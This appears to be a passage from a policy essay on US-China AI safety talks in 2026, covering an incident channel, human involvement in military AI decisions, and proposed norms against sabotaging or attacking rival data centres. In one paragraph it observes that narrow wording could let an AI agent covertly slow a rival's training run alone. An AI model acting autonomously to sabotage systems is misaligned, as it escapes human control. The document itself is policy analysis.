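The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that such talks give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and a list of vulnerabilities would help a saboteur.

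China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The notice of the agreement from Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions risks, benefits and incidents, but not sabotage (*Urgent*, 2026).

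Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

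Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at others to "major" actions and operations. The narrower wording would probably not cover a covert attempt to slow a training run, so an agent could carry out such an attempt alone without breaking the agreement.

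The agreement extends one from late 2024, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had helped prepare for that earlier agreement. An understanding about sabotage would be harder to reach, since both governments would first have to admit that they might do it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

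Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). This diplomatic position reveals little about how Chinese strategists would react to a suspicious slowdown. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden, severe disadvantage. If so, Beijing has less reason to sabotage American projects than MAIM predicts, at least for now.

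Each side has also suspected that warnings about AI danger are a trick. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, Chinese leaders and state-backed media called the warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. The rhetoric had cooled by the end of the month, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which reports both reactions.

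### Promising not to attack data centres

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on a voluntary norm that might apply. Under it, states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that violate international law. It is unclear whether a data centre that trains AI models counts as critical infrastructure. One that also stores hospital records is more likely to count, which might encourage a government to house AI training and hospital records together.

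In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. A similar agreement on AI could start with the large data centres that satellites can already see, so neither side would reveal much by listing them. It would need to cover covert interference with training as well as bombing, and the interference would be much harder to prove.

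Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite norm to develop, with governments coming to regard a bid for superintelligence as a grave provocation and sabotage of it as self-defence. A state could try to combine the two norms by promising to leave a rival's data centres alone as long as inspectors found no recursion there. The promise would be only as reliable as the inspections, and a government that wanted to attack would have a reason to dispute their results.
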